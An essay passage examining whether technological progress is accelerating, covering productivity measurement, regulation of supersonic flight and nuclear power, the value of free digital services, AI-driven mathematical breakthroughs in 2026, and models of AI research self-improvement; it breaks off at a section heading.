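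Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may be know-how. It may also be monopoly profit or over-optimism, and this ambiguity is the weakest part of the method. Their correction, chiefly for software, puts the level of American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. This adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth after 2004. But most of the gap had opened by 2004, so the correction also raises growth in earlier years and reduces the slowdown by less than 0.3 points.

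### Two technologies that worked but did not spread

Some technologies are absent from daily life even though engineers made them work decades ago. Supersonic airliners and nuclear power are the usual examples, and people disagree about how much to blame regulation for each.

#### Supersonic passenger flight

Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and cut the London to New York flight from more than seven hours to about three and a half. Airlines had taken out options on more than 70 aircraft, but only 14 entered service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France, whose governments had paid for its development.

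Concorde was expensive to fly. It used about as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 carrying roughly four times as many passengers, and oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74. High fares limited demand to people who would pay a great deal to save a few hours. Concorde also couldn't fly nonstop across the Pacific, where it would have saved the most time. Safety mattered less. The one fatal crash, in 2000, hastened Concorde's retirement but can't explain why no airline besides British Airways and Air France had bought it in the previous 24 years.

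Regulation removed many of the remaining routes in 1973, when the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom. The government had tested booms over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them.

The timing suggests that the ban was not decisive. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options in January 1973, before it took effect, although regulators had proposed it in 1970, so the airlines may have expected it. The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, is a better test because it flew over land, between Moscow and Alma-Ata, but Aeroflot still withdrew it from passenger service after 55 flights.

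In *Make America Boom Again* (2016), Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond argue that the main harm from America's ban on overland supersonic flight came later, because the ban left companies with little reason to develop smaller and quieter supersonic jets. Concorde's fuel bills can't refute this, since the claim is about the jets that could have followed it. In June 2025 a presidential order told American regulators to lift the ban, which should eventually allow a fair test of the claim. If airlines still don't fly supersonic jets across America some years after the rules allow it, cost was probably the main obstacle.

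#### Nuclear power and Hall's account

The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall makes the broadest case against regulation in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He argues that the energy available to civilisation had grown by about 7% a year for centuries, until growth in energy use per person stopped in the 1970s. The science-fiction predictions that failed, such as flying cars, were mostly those that needed a lot of energy. He blames regulators, lawsuits and a cultural hostility to energy use, and considers nuclear power one of the clearest cases.

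Construction costs give him some support. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that American reactors got cheaper at first, but that costs later rose steeply, most of all for reactors under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. New safety rules made builders redo finished work, and delays added interest costs. Costs rose much less in several other countries and fell in South Korea, so reactors are not inevitably expensive. The safety record doesn't explain much either, because nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal.

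But demand had weakened before the accident. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year in the 1960s, enough to double in a decade, and utilities ordered reactors on that basis. At 3% a year, roughly the rate after 1973, use rises by only 34% in a decade, so utilities needed only about a third of the extra capacity they had planned. They had cancelled dozens of reactors by 1979.

Poor construction management also raised costs. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. On recent projects, workers got as little as one-thirteenth as much done per hour as the industry had expected. Regulation probably causes some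 of the extra supervision, as Hall could argue, but it is hard to see how it could account for all of the higher costs and low productivity.

Regulation therefore seems to have held back nuclear power more than Concorde, and it wasn't the only cause in either case. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, so different policies can produce a different result. Even if Hall is entirely right, his account doesn't justify a forecast of steady acceleration. Kurzweil predicted what would happen in the world, including its laws and prices, so a technology that regulators keep out of use still counts as missing.

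### Why free services barely enter GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts goods and services at the price buyers pay. It has never included the benefit buyers get beyond that price, which economists call consumer surplus. A search engine is free to use, so nearly all of its value to users is consumer surplus, and the advertising revenue that funds it is small by comparison. GDP can even fall if people stop buying cameras and road maps because their phones do both jobs.

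National accountants have a reason for leaving the value people get from using Facebook out of GDP. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) point out that using Facebook mainly requires the user's own time. They compare it to watching television or playing football with one's children, which people also value and GDP also leaves out.

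#### What people would accept to give them up

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) tried to measure the missing value in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*. They asked American Facebook users to choose between keeping the service and being paid to give it up for a month. The payment varied between participants, so the share who accepted each amount shows how much users value Facebook. To encourage honest answers, they carried out the choice for one in every 200 participants, who had to stay off Facebook to get the money.

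The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and about $38 in 2017. At the 2016 price, a year of Facebook is worth about $580. Multiplying that by some 200 million American users gives roughly $116 billion, though the true total depends on the mean value, which may be higher than the median.

The researchers also asked about whole categories of service. No money changed hands for these answers.

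| Service | Median payment to give it up for a year, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | $3,648 |
| Video streaming | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music streaming | $168 |
| Instant messaging | $155 |

These large sums should not be taken too literally. Twelve months of Facebook alone, at the 2017 price, comes to about $450, which is more than the median value of a year of all social media. People may also struggle to imagine a year without any search engine, and many need one for their jobs.

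#### Whether the missing output is too large to be hidden

The economist Chad Syverson asked how much output economists would have to be missing for the productivity slowdown to be an illusion. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, which a journal published in 2017, compares growth in output per hour in 1995–2004 with growth from 2005 to late 2015. For the whole economy, growth was 0.324 percentage points lower per quarter in the later period. Over 43 quarters this compounds to

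1.00324⁴³ ≈ 1.15,

so output in 2015 would have been 15% higher without the slowdown. GDP was then $18.06 trillion a year, which makes the missing output about $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 for every person in the country. In later slides, Syverson put it at about $3 trillion.

He then tested the idea that digital technology was hiding this output:

- Countries where digital technology makes up more of the economy did not have larger slowdowns, as they should if it were the source of the error.
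- The largest published estimate of the value of internet services, which included users' time on generous assumptions, came to less than a third of the missing output.
- If digital industries had really produced it all, their output per hour would have risen by 363% in 11 years.
- Income in the national accounts did exceed output, as it would if firms paid workers to make free products. But this began in 1998, during the boom, and the extra income went to profits instead of wages.

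The choice experiments came later and produced higher values than the studies Syverson used. The categories in the table add up to about $32,000 a year, nearly four times his $8,400. But his calculation covers only benefits new since 2004, and people were already using search engines, email and online shops by then. The other five categories total about $5,500. Even that overstates the hidden gain, because it adds together services that partly replace one another, includes some that people pay for, and applies to internet users rather than the whole population.

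The table may also fail to explain away the slowdown, because its two most valuable categories, email and search engines, spread mainly during the boom of 1995–2004. Adding their value to GDP would raise growth in those years too, perhaps by more than in later years, in which case the slowdown would look worse.

Byrne and colleagues found that official statistics understate how quickly computers improve, but that this mattered more before 2004, when more of them were made in America. After they corrected for hardware, software, internet quality and several other things, the slowdown in output per hour was slightly larger than in the official figures. Growth also slowed in industries such as retail and manufacturing, where measurement is relatively good.

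Poor measurement is also an old problem. Statisticians added mobile phones and video recorders to the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, by which time their prices had fallen by around 80%. An error of constant size lowers measured growth equally in every period, so it can't make growth appear to slow. The error would have to grow, and Byrne and colleagues found no evidence that it had since the early 2000s.

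### When a delay becomes a failed prediction

Any missing advance can be explained as a delay, so the explanation is testable only if the person giving it states how long the delay should last, what causes it and what should appear first if they are right. In 1901, someone explaining the delay in gains from electrification could have met these conditions by saying that the layout of old factories was the cause, that the delay would last until owners replaced them, and that a few rebuilt factories already had reported output gains of 20 to 30%.

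Delay is also a weaker defence of steady acceleration than it seems, because a constant delay doesn't hide acceleration. If the pace of technology doubles every decade and every advance takes 20 years to show, people see only a quarter of the current pace, but what they see still doubles every decade. The delay would have to keep getting longer for a rising number of advances per year to look constant.

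The productivity boom of 1995 to 2004 was the first real test of the delay reply for computers, and at first the evidence supported it. The boom began 24 years after the first commercial microprocessor, whereas the surge of the 1920s began 37 years after Edison's power station. Computers were clearly part of the cause. Bakker and colleagues cite an estimate that making and using information technology contributed 1.5 of the 2.8 percentage points of annual growth in output per hour. Shops and wholesalers had reorganised their supply chains around the technology, much as manufacturers had once rearranged their machines.

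Some observers concluded that the long wait was over. The US Commerce Department's *Digital Economy 2000* (2000) suggested that the economy may have entered a new era like the one that followed the dynamo and the internal combustion engine. A year earlier, David and Wright had warned that it could be too early for disappointment, but that a surge was not certain. Gordon doubted the comparison with the great inventions. In *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000), he traced the acceleration to technical progress in durable goods manufacturing and to heavy spending on computers in other sectors.

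Four years later the boom was over, whereas the high growth that began with factory electrification lasted into the 1970s. Byrne and colleagues think firms had by then made the easiest improvements, such as cutting stocks and office staff. Acemoglu and colleagues looked at manufacturing industries that use a lot of information technology and found no sign of faster productivity growth after the late 1990s. Where they found productivity gains in earlier years, output had fallen relative to other industries and employment had fallen even more.

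Those who blamed delay then proposed a second wave of growth. Syverson told the American Economic Association that electrification had brought a decade of fast growth, a slowdown and then a second acceleration, and that information technology had not yet reached its second. He dated the electrification slowdown to about 1924 to 1932. A slowdown of the same length that began in 2004 would have ended around 2012. But *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) still described a slowdown that had lasted more than 15 years and affected 27 of 32 rich countries.

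By then, the forecast that computers would produce a second wave on the same timetable as electricity had failed. Someone who expects AI to produce it is making a new prediction, with a different technology and a later starting date, and has to say how long the wave should take to arrive.

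## Whether AI has begun to supply the missing advances

Since May 2026, AI has been solving several famous mathematical problems a month, the nearest thing yet to the stream of advances that singularity forecasts imply. Its effects elsewhere are more mixed. AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws and improved at least one kind of medical screening, and more than half of working-age Americans use it, but travel, housing and lifespans look much as they did before.

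### Mathematics since May 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

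A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of Lean's maintainers and users had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement experts had already vetted for Lean's shared library, and several independently written checkers accepted the logic.

The proof came exactly six months after the first result in the table, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out.

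| Month in 2026 | Problem | Open since | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart | 1946 | An OpenAI model disproved it |
| July | Jacobian conjecture, on when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another | 1939 | Alpöge and Claude disproved it in three or more dimensions |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down | 2000, as a prize problem | An OpenAI model solved it |
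| October | 372 problems from most areas of mathematics | Various | An OpenAI model solved most of them fully |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Alpöge and Claude proved it |

These results came quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Alpöge announced the Jacobian result on a Sunday afternoon and that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. The Navier–Stokes solution took OpenAI's model 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

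Few people expected this. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. Understanding AI reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

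#### The October release

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined OpenAI's October release of 722 papers. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and the papers cover 372 of them, or 9%. They fully solve about 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. The average result used about three hours of ordinary computing, which *On mass-produced math* prices very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

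Some of the proofs had errors. OpenAI withdrew three within days and repaired 14 others, and the blog post *Slopocalypse* calls the whole collection disorganised and sloppy. But many of the proofs come with Lean code that a computer has checked. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%, while Hindustan Times counts 127 problems, or 34%. Even if the lower count is right and every unchecked proof is wrong, OpenAI would still have published more than 120 solutions to open problems in one day.

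#### Comparing 2026 with earlier years

The best historical comparison is in djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). The blogger ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked when the top 100 were resolved. Mathematicians or AI resolved 32 of them in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. That is an annual rate of 64, or 16 times the previous single-year record of four.

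Ranking by mentions favours problems that stayed open for a long time, because papers keep mentioning them. The list therefore probably understates how fast mathematicians solved problems overall before 2026. But this bias can't explain the jump, since these were problems nobody had managed to solve. The jump also can't last long on a fixed list, because at the recent rate the remaining 68 problems would run out in about 13 months.

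Other lists show a similar pattern. *Q* (2026), by the AI-testing organisation METR, surveys 100 problems that the mathematician Ben Green has circulated since 2018. People solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. By August 2026, three more had been fully or partly solved, two of them with AI. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare their importance in pairs, and Leech and colleagues count 90 of those 500 among the October results.

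The problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős are a less useful measure, even though there are hundreds of them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 changed from "open" to "solved" on the main website between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month. But mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone updating the list, so its records don't give a reliable rate of solutions for the years before AI.

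In August, METR concluded only that mathematics had probably sped up and that the size of the change was hard to measure. The Navier–Stokes solution, the October release and the Riemann proof all came later, and after them the acceleration is hard to dispute. Recency bias, the main weakness of lists of historical milestones, can't have produced this pattern, because mathematicians listed the problems before anyone had solved them.

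#### What the results are good for

Many mathematicians care less about whether a conjecture is true than about the ideas needed to prove it. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies risked closing lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter.

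According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers took only a week to adapt the unit distance proof and disprove another major conjecture. The Riemann proof, however, is still too long and untidy for anyone to know what it will contribute.

Practical uses are rarer still. One of the October papers proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, but Leech and colleagues rate the result's practical value as "none". It removes randomness from some algorithms, but the randomized versions were already fast. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, the recent breakthroughs don't yet matter to readers' lives at all.

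Amnon Shashua, who founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye and now runs an AI start-up, disagrees. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, he argues that progress in mathematics has enormous practical consequences because all science builds on it. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but he is right that pure mathematics sometimes becomes useful, although this can take centuries. Leonhard Euler published the theorem behind RSA encryption in 1763, and RSA dates from 1977.

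### Which other kinds of discovery have sped up

METR also looked for a change in the rate of discovery outside mathematics, using January 2026 as the likely turning point. The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. The last column of the table converts the 2026 figures to a full year and compares them with 2025.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
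|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (file transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI probably caused most of the rise in the first two rows. Researchers credited it with finding 15 of the 36 flaws in cURL and at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL. Only 1.3% of the Microsoft reports mention AI, so much of that increase may come from people searching harder, perhaps because they feared attackers would use AI. The number of cURL flaws rated above "low" severity also rose, from 2 in 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026.

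This is real acceleration, but ordinary users see little of it beyond more frequent updates. In the first half of 2026, one security firm recorded a 45% increase in disclosed flaws but only a 10% increase in flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, though exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure.

METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms' efficiency gains and called this a puzzle. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the standard rating scale since 2013, with no sign of a change in pace. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four releases from 2022 to 2025.

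Answers that a computer can easily check may be necessary for rapid progress, but they are evidently not enough. A common explanation for AI's success in mathematics is that such checking lets models practise on a huge number of problems, but a computer can also easily check whether one chess program beats another. METR suggests other reasons for the difference in progress. People may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, or some tasks may suit language models better.

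In the natural sciences, the need for experiments limits how much AI can speed up progress. Defector notes that physicists still need experiments to choose between theories that are equally consistent on paper. Even if a model quickly produced many good theories, laboratories would still have to test them.

### How fast the models are improving

Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are rising very rapidly. ARC-AGI-3, for example, places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

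Scores rose more slowly on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. The best-known model of spring 2025 scored 3% on it, and the top score took 18 months to reach 95.8%. The top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to 79% in eight months. Companies now work harder on such tests, so the faster rise probably reflects more effort as well as better models.

Unlike a percentage score, task length has no ceiling, so it is a better measure of long-run progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and used those times to find the length of task that each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and about every four months from 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies task length by 3.3 in a year, and doubling every four months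 multiplies it by 8.

The trend has steepened, but computer chips also improved exponentially for decades without changing daily life nearly as fast. High scores on some tasks also don't guarantee usefulness on others. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

### What has changed for ordinary people

More than a billion people now use AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, they compare its spread with that of earlier technologies.

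| Technology | Starting point | Share using it after about two years | After about three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 45% | 55% |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 20% | 30% |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | – | 20% |

Generative AI clearly spread faster at first than the personal computer, but it was also easier to adopt. A computer cost thousands of dollars in 1981, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that people already owned. Someone who tries a chatbot also counts as a user, whereas someone who tried a friend's computer did not count as an owner.

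Growth from 45% to 55% in a year is less exceptional. On a logistic curve, that rate implies about 11 years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with 15 years for radio and 24 for the internet to spread through the same range of homes. Television probably spread faster than AI. AI adoption is therefore among the fastest on record, but not so fast that explaining it requires a new theory of technological change.

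AI already has a large effect on some people's work. The Decoder quotes the mathematician Abhishek Saha, who spent a day using an AI model for routine research that would previously have taken him weeks. Programmers have had a similar experience, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. But few jobs consist mainly of doing mathematics or writing code.

Personal agents could spread the change more widely, since they browse the web, send emails and buy things for their users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had opened accounts with the company's Muse agent in a month and a half. That is a fast start, but it is only about 3% of the two countries' population, and the number of accounts doesn't measure how many people let the agent shop for them.

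Apart from driverless taxis in some cities, little of this has changed physical living conditions. Shortly before the Riemann proof, a fault in a single router grounded flights across the United States. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages* argues that nobody had asked AI to look for such weak points. Priorities are part of the problem, as the article says, but even if AI found the weak points, somebody would still have to replace the routers.

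### Medicine

The strongest evidence that AI already benefits patients comes from breast-cancer screening. A Swedish trial reported in *The Lancet* (Gommers et al., 2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists, without raising more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the number of scan readings radiologists had to do by 44%.

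Finding more cancers is useful only if those cancers would have caused harm. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better guide, because these include tumours that screening missed. It was 12% lower with AI, but a difference of that size could have arisen by chance. The trial supports using AI in screening, which may save lives. But AI screening has not changed medicine as antibiotics did, and patients might not notice any difference.

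Drugs developed with AI are at an earlier stage. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein involved in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug that blocks that protein. In a trial of 71 patients published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the result justifies a larger trial but few firm conclusions.

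A long wait for drugs developed with AI was to be expected. In 2022, Google DeepMind gave researchers access to about 200 million protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold system, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. New drugs commonly take 10 to 15 years to reach patients, so those that began with AlphaFold's predictions should mostly arrive between 2032 and 2037. Unlike many explanations that appeal to delay, this one has a known cause and a deadline, and it will have failed if AI-designed drugs are still rare in the late 2030s.

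### Productivity since 2022

American productivity has grown faster since ChatGPT appeared. Bick, Blandin and Deming report that output per hour rose by about 2.2% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.4% a year from 2015 to 2019. By mid-2025, output per hour was 1.9% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate.

They also asked workers how much time AI saved them. From the answers, they estimate that AI could have raised productivity by up to 1.3% since late 2022, or about two-thirds of the extra growth. This is probably too high. People are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken, and an employee who finishes early may not produce more. Growth also picked up in 2023, before most firms had done much with AI.

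Total factor productivity has followed a similar pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported growth of 0.7% in 2023 and 1.3% in 2024, an average of 1.0%. That is higher than the 0.5 to 0.6% of 2004–2022 and equal to Gordon's figure for the boom around 2000, but about half the average for 1920–1970.

Two years of good growth could easily have a cause other than AI. If slow and fast growth regimes last 15 years on average, as in the estimate Fernald and Li use, a slow regime has about a 24% chance of ending within any given four years, even without AI. And a return to the growth of the late 1990s would not be the acceleration Kurzweil describes.

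The productivity figures would also leave out much of AI's success in mathematics. National accountants value most research at its cost, because results such as theorems aren't sold. At $1,000 each, the 372 results of October 2026 would add $372,000 to an American economy of about $30 trillion, however important they turned out to be. Firms that are still reorganising around AI may also look less productive than they are, as in the J-curve. Modest statistics therefore don't prove that AI is unimportant, but they aren't evidence of a boom.

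### One major advance or many

The number of major advances since 2022 depends heavily on whether AI counts once or whether each of its uses counts separately.

| What counts as an advance | Examples since the end of 2022 | One a year or more? |
|---|---|---|
| A new general-purpose technology | AI | No |
| A product that changes how most people live or work | Chatbots, in countries where most adults use them | No |
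| A change in how a whole profession works | Programming, mathematics and perhaps one or two others | Roughly |
| The solution of a famous problem | 32 of djbinder's 100 in six months | Yes, many times over |

AI has so far produced at most one advance that has changed how most people live or work, which is the test closest to the objection. Even that one is debatable, because many people use chatbots only occasionally and live much as before. Modis also counts AI as a single milestone. By this test, major advances are still not arriving at about one a year as of December 2026, so premise 2 of the objection remains true.

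Counting each profession separately looks more favourable to a singularity but gives little evidence of acceleration, because the same rule has to apply to the past, as with the smartphone. The 1920s would then get separate entries for factory workers, farmers who bought tractors and musicians who could now perform on the radio.

Premise 2 is false for mathematics, where djbinder's list applies one standard to every year since 1992 and still shows an enormous jump. Extending that conclusion to technology as a whole requires arguing that other fields will follow, and METR's mixed results show that even fields with easily checked answers don't all follow at the same time.

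In 1900, electricity would have counted as one major advance, but a historian can reasonably count the refrigerators, washing machines and radios that followed as separate inventions. If AI develops the same way, chatbots will be the first of several major advances. Agents, robots and AI-designed drugs are the obvious candidates, and each would have to reach most people before it counted. Even then, AI would not supply the advances that steady acceleration predicted for the two decades before it.

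## Whether AI could restart acceleration across the economy

Forecasters who accept that major advances are not arriving every year often argue that they will once AI does the research. For that to happen, AI research would have to speed itself up faster than new ideas get harder to find. The gains would then have to reach medicine, transport, housing and the other things people spend most of their money on.

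### The condition for self-improvement

A doubling of capability means that AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can do twice as much research. The parameter r is the number of capability doublings that researchers get each time their total research input since the start of the field doubles.

If AI supplies all of that input, whether progress speeds up depends on r. One more doubling of capability requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but research now runs twice as fast as before. Each doubling therefore takes

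2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the previous one. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | Time taken if r = 2 | Time taken if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 48 months |
| 4th | 4.2 months | 96 months |

With an r of 2, growth is hyperbolic, and any number of doublings fits into 41 months. With an r of 0.5, the first three doublings take seven years and the fourth takes another eight. Progress continues in that case, but AI can't keep up the pace without more people or more chips.

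The formula reaches infinity only because the doublings become instantaneous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth can't reach infinity unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. This seems unlikely, because training a new model takes weeks or months. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, which would be enough to transform an economy.

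### How large r might be

Bloom and colleagues' figures imply very different values of r in different fields. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. American total factor productivity doubled about one and a half times between 1930 and 2004 while research effort doubled about four and a half times, so r was about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases. Despite the high r, chip progress did not accelerate on its own, because a chip with more transistors can't do the work of a chip engineer.

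For AI software, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need only about one-sixth as much computing power for training each year to reach the same capability, which means efficiency doubles about 2.6 times a year. r is 2.6 divided by the number of times research input doubled in the same year, but outsiders don't know well how much research input grew.

Research input also includes the compute that researchers use for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and AI adds only labour, a doubling of labour raises total input by a factor of √2, or half a doubling. This halves the effective value of r.

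| Yearly growth in research input | r if labour and compute both grow | r if AI adds only labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 times | 1.0 | 0.5 |

These illustrative growth rates show how two people could accept the same sixfold gain and still disagree about whether AI can sustain its own progress.

Recent evidence from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, bears on both columns. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to limit progress by capping how well base models predict text. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家, 2026), Kaplan said that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well but score 127, 142.5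 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. He attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

This supports the idea of a software loop, because developers can evidently make models much more capable without making them much better at predicting text. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If so, adding AI researchers without adding chips would have much less effect.

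The two inputs are hard to separate using past trends because they grew together. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that compute and the length of task AI can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute also slows AI progress. They assume that a software-only explosion can't happen, so their model isn't evidence against one.

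### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam makes the most detailed recent case against such an explosion. He estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very rapidly by the standards of other technologies, but to need growing amounts of money and compute because each step is harder than the last.

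Naam's most striking evidence is OpenAI's data on how often its models complete research tasks without help. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes. METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview reached the same rate on three-hour tasks, but those were coding tasks, which are easier to specify and check. Naam adds that Anthropic reported that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of its research tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

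July's results were similar to the seven-month average. If the 15-minute figure had been doubling every four months, as task length on METR's tests has since 2024, July's figure should have been clearly higher. If it starts doubling at that rate now, it will take about two and a half years to reach a 40-hour week. OpenAI's data are therefore good evidence that full automation had not arrived by mid-2026, but weaker evidence about r, which describes what happens after it arrives.

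#### Forethought's higher estimate

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from AI that can do all AI research. The AI's creators could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, so progress would jump even before better AI began to speed up research further. Progress would then keep accelerating only if this feedback outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

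In a follow-up, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimated a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. Starting from the present doubling time of about 4.6 months, the whole series would take about three and a half years, or less if automation gave progress an initial jump. But r would fall as software approached its physical limits, so the series would end early.

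Much of the gap between this estimate and Naam's comes from different assumptions about how much extra researchers help. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents at once solves more problems sooner but does little to solve harder ones. If he is right, a million automated researchers would help far less than Forethought's model assumes. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly expects friction and repetition to increase as developers add agents.

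The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, takes the opposite view. He thinks AI research is as easy to check, and so to practise, as the mathematics that AI has suddenly become so good at. An AI that works ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do roughly 50 times as much in a week (ten times the speed and 168 hours instead of 40 gives 42). But unlike most proofs, experiments on large models take time and chips, even if the results are easy to check.

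*Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a METR note, describes the effect of better models on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the self-improvement loop. It lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That conclusion seems right, given how far apart the estimates are.

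### The speed-up at Anthropic

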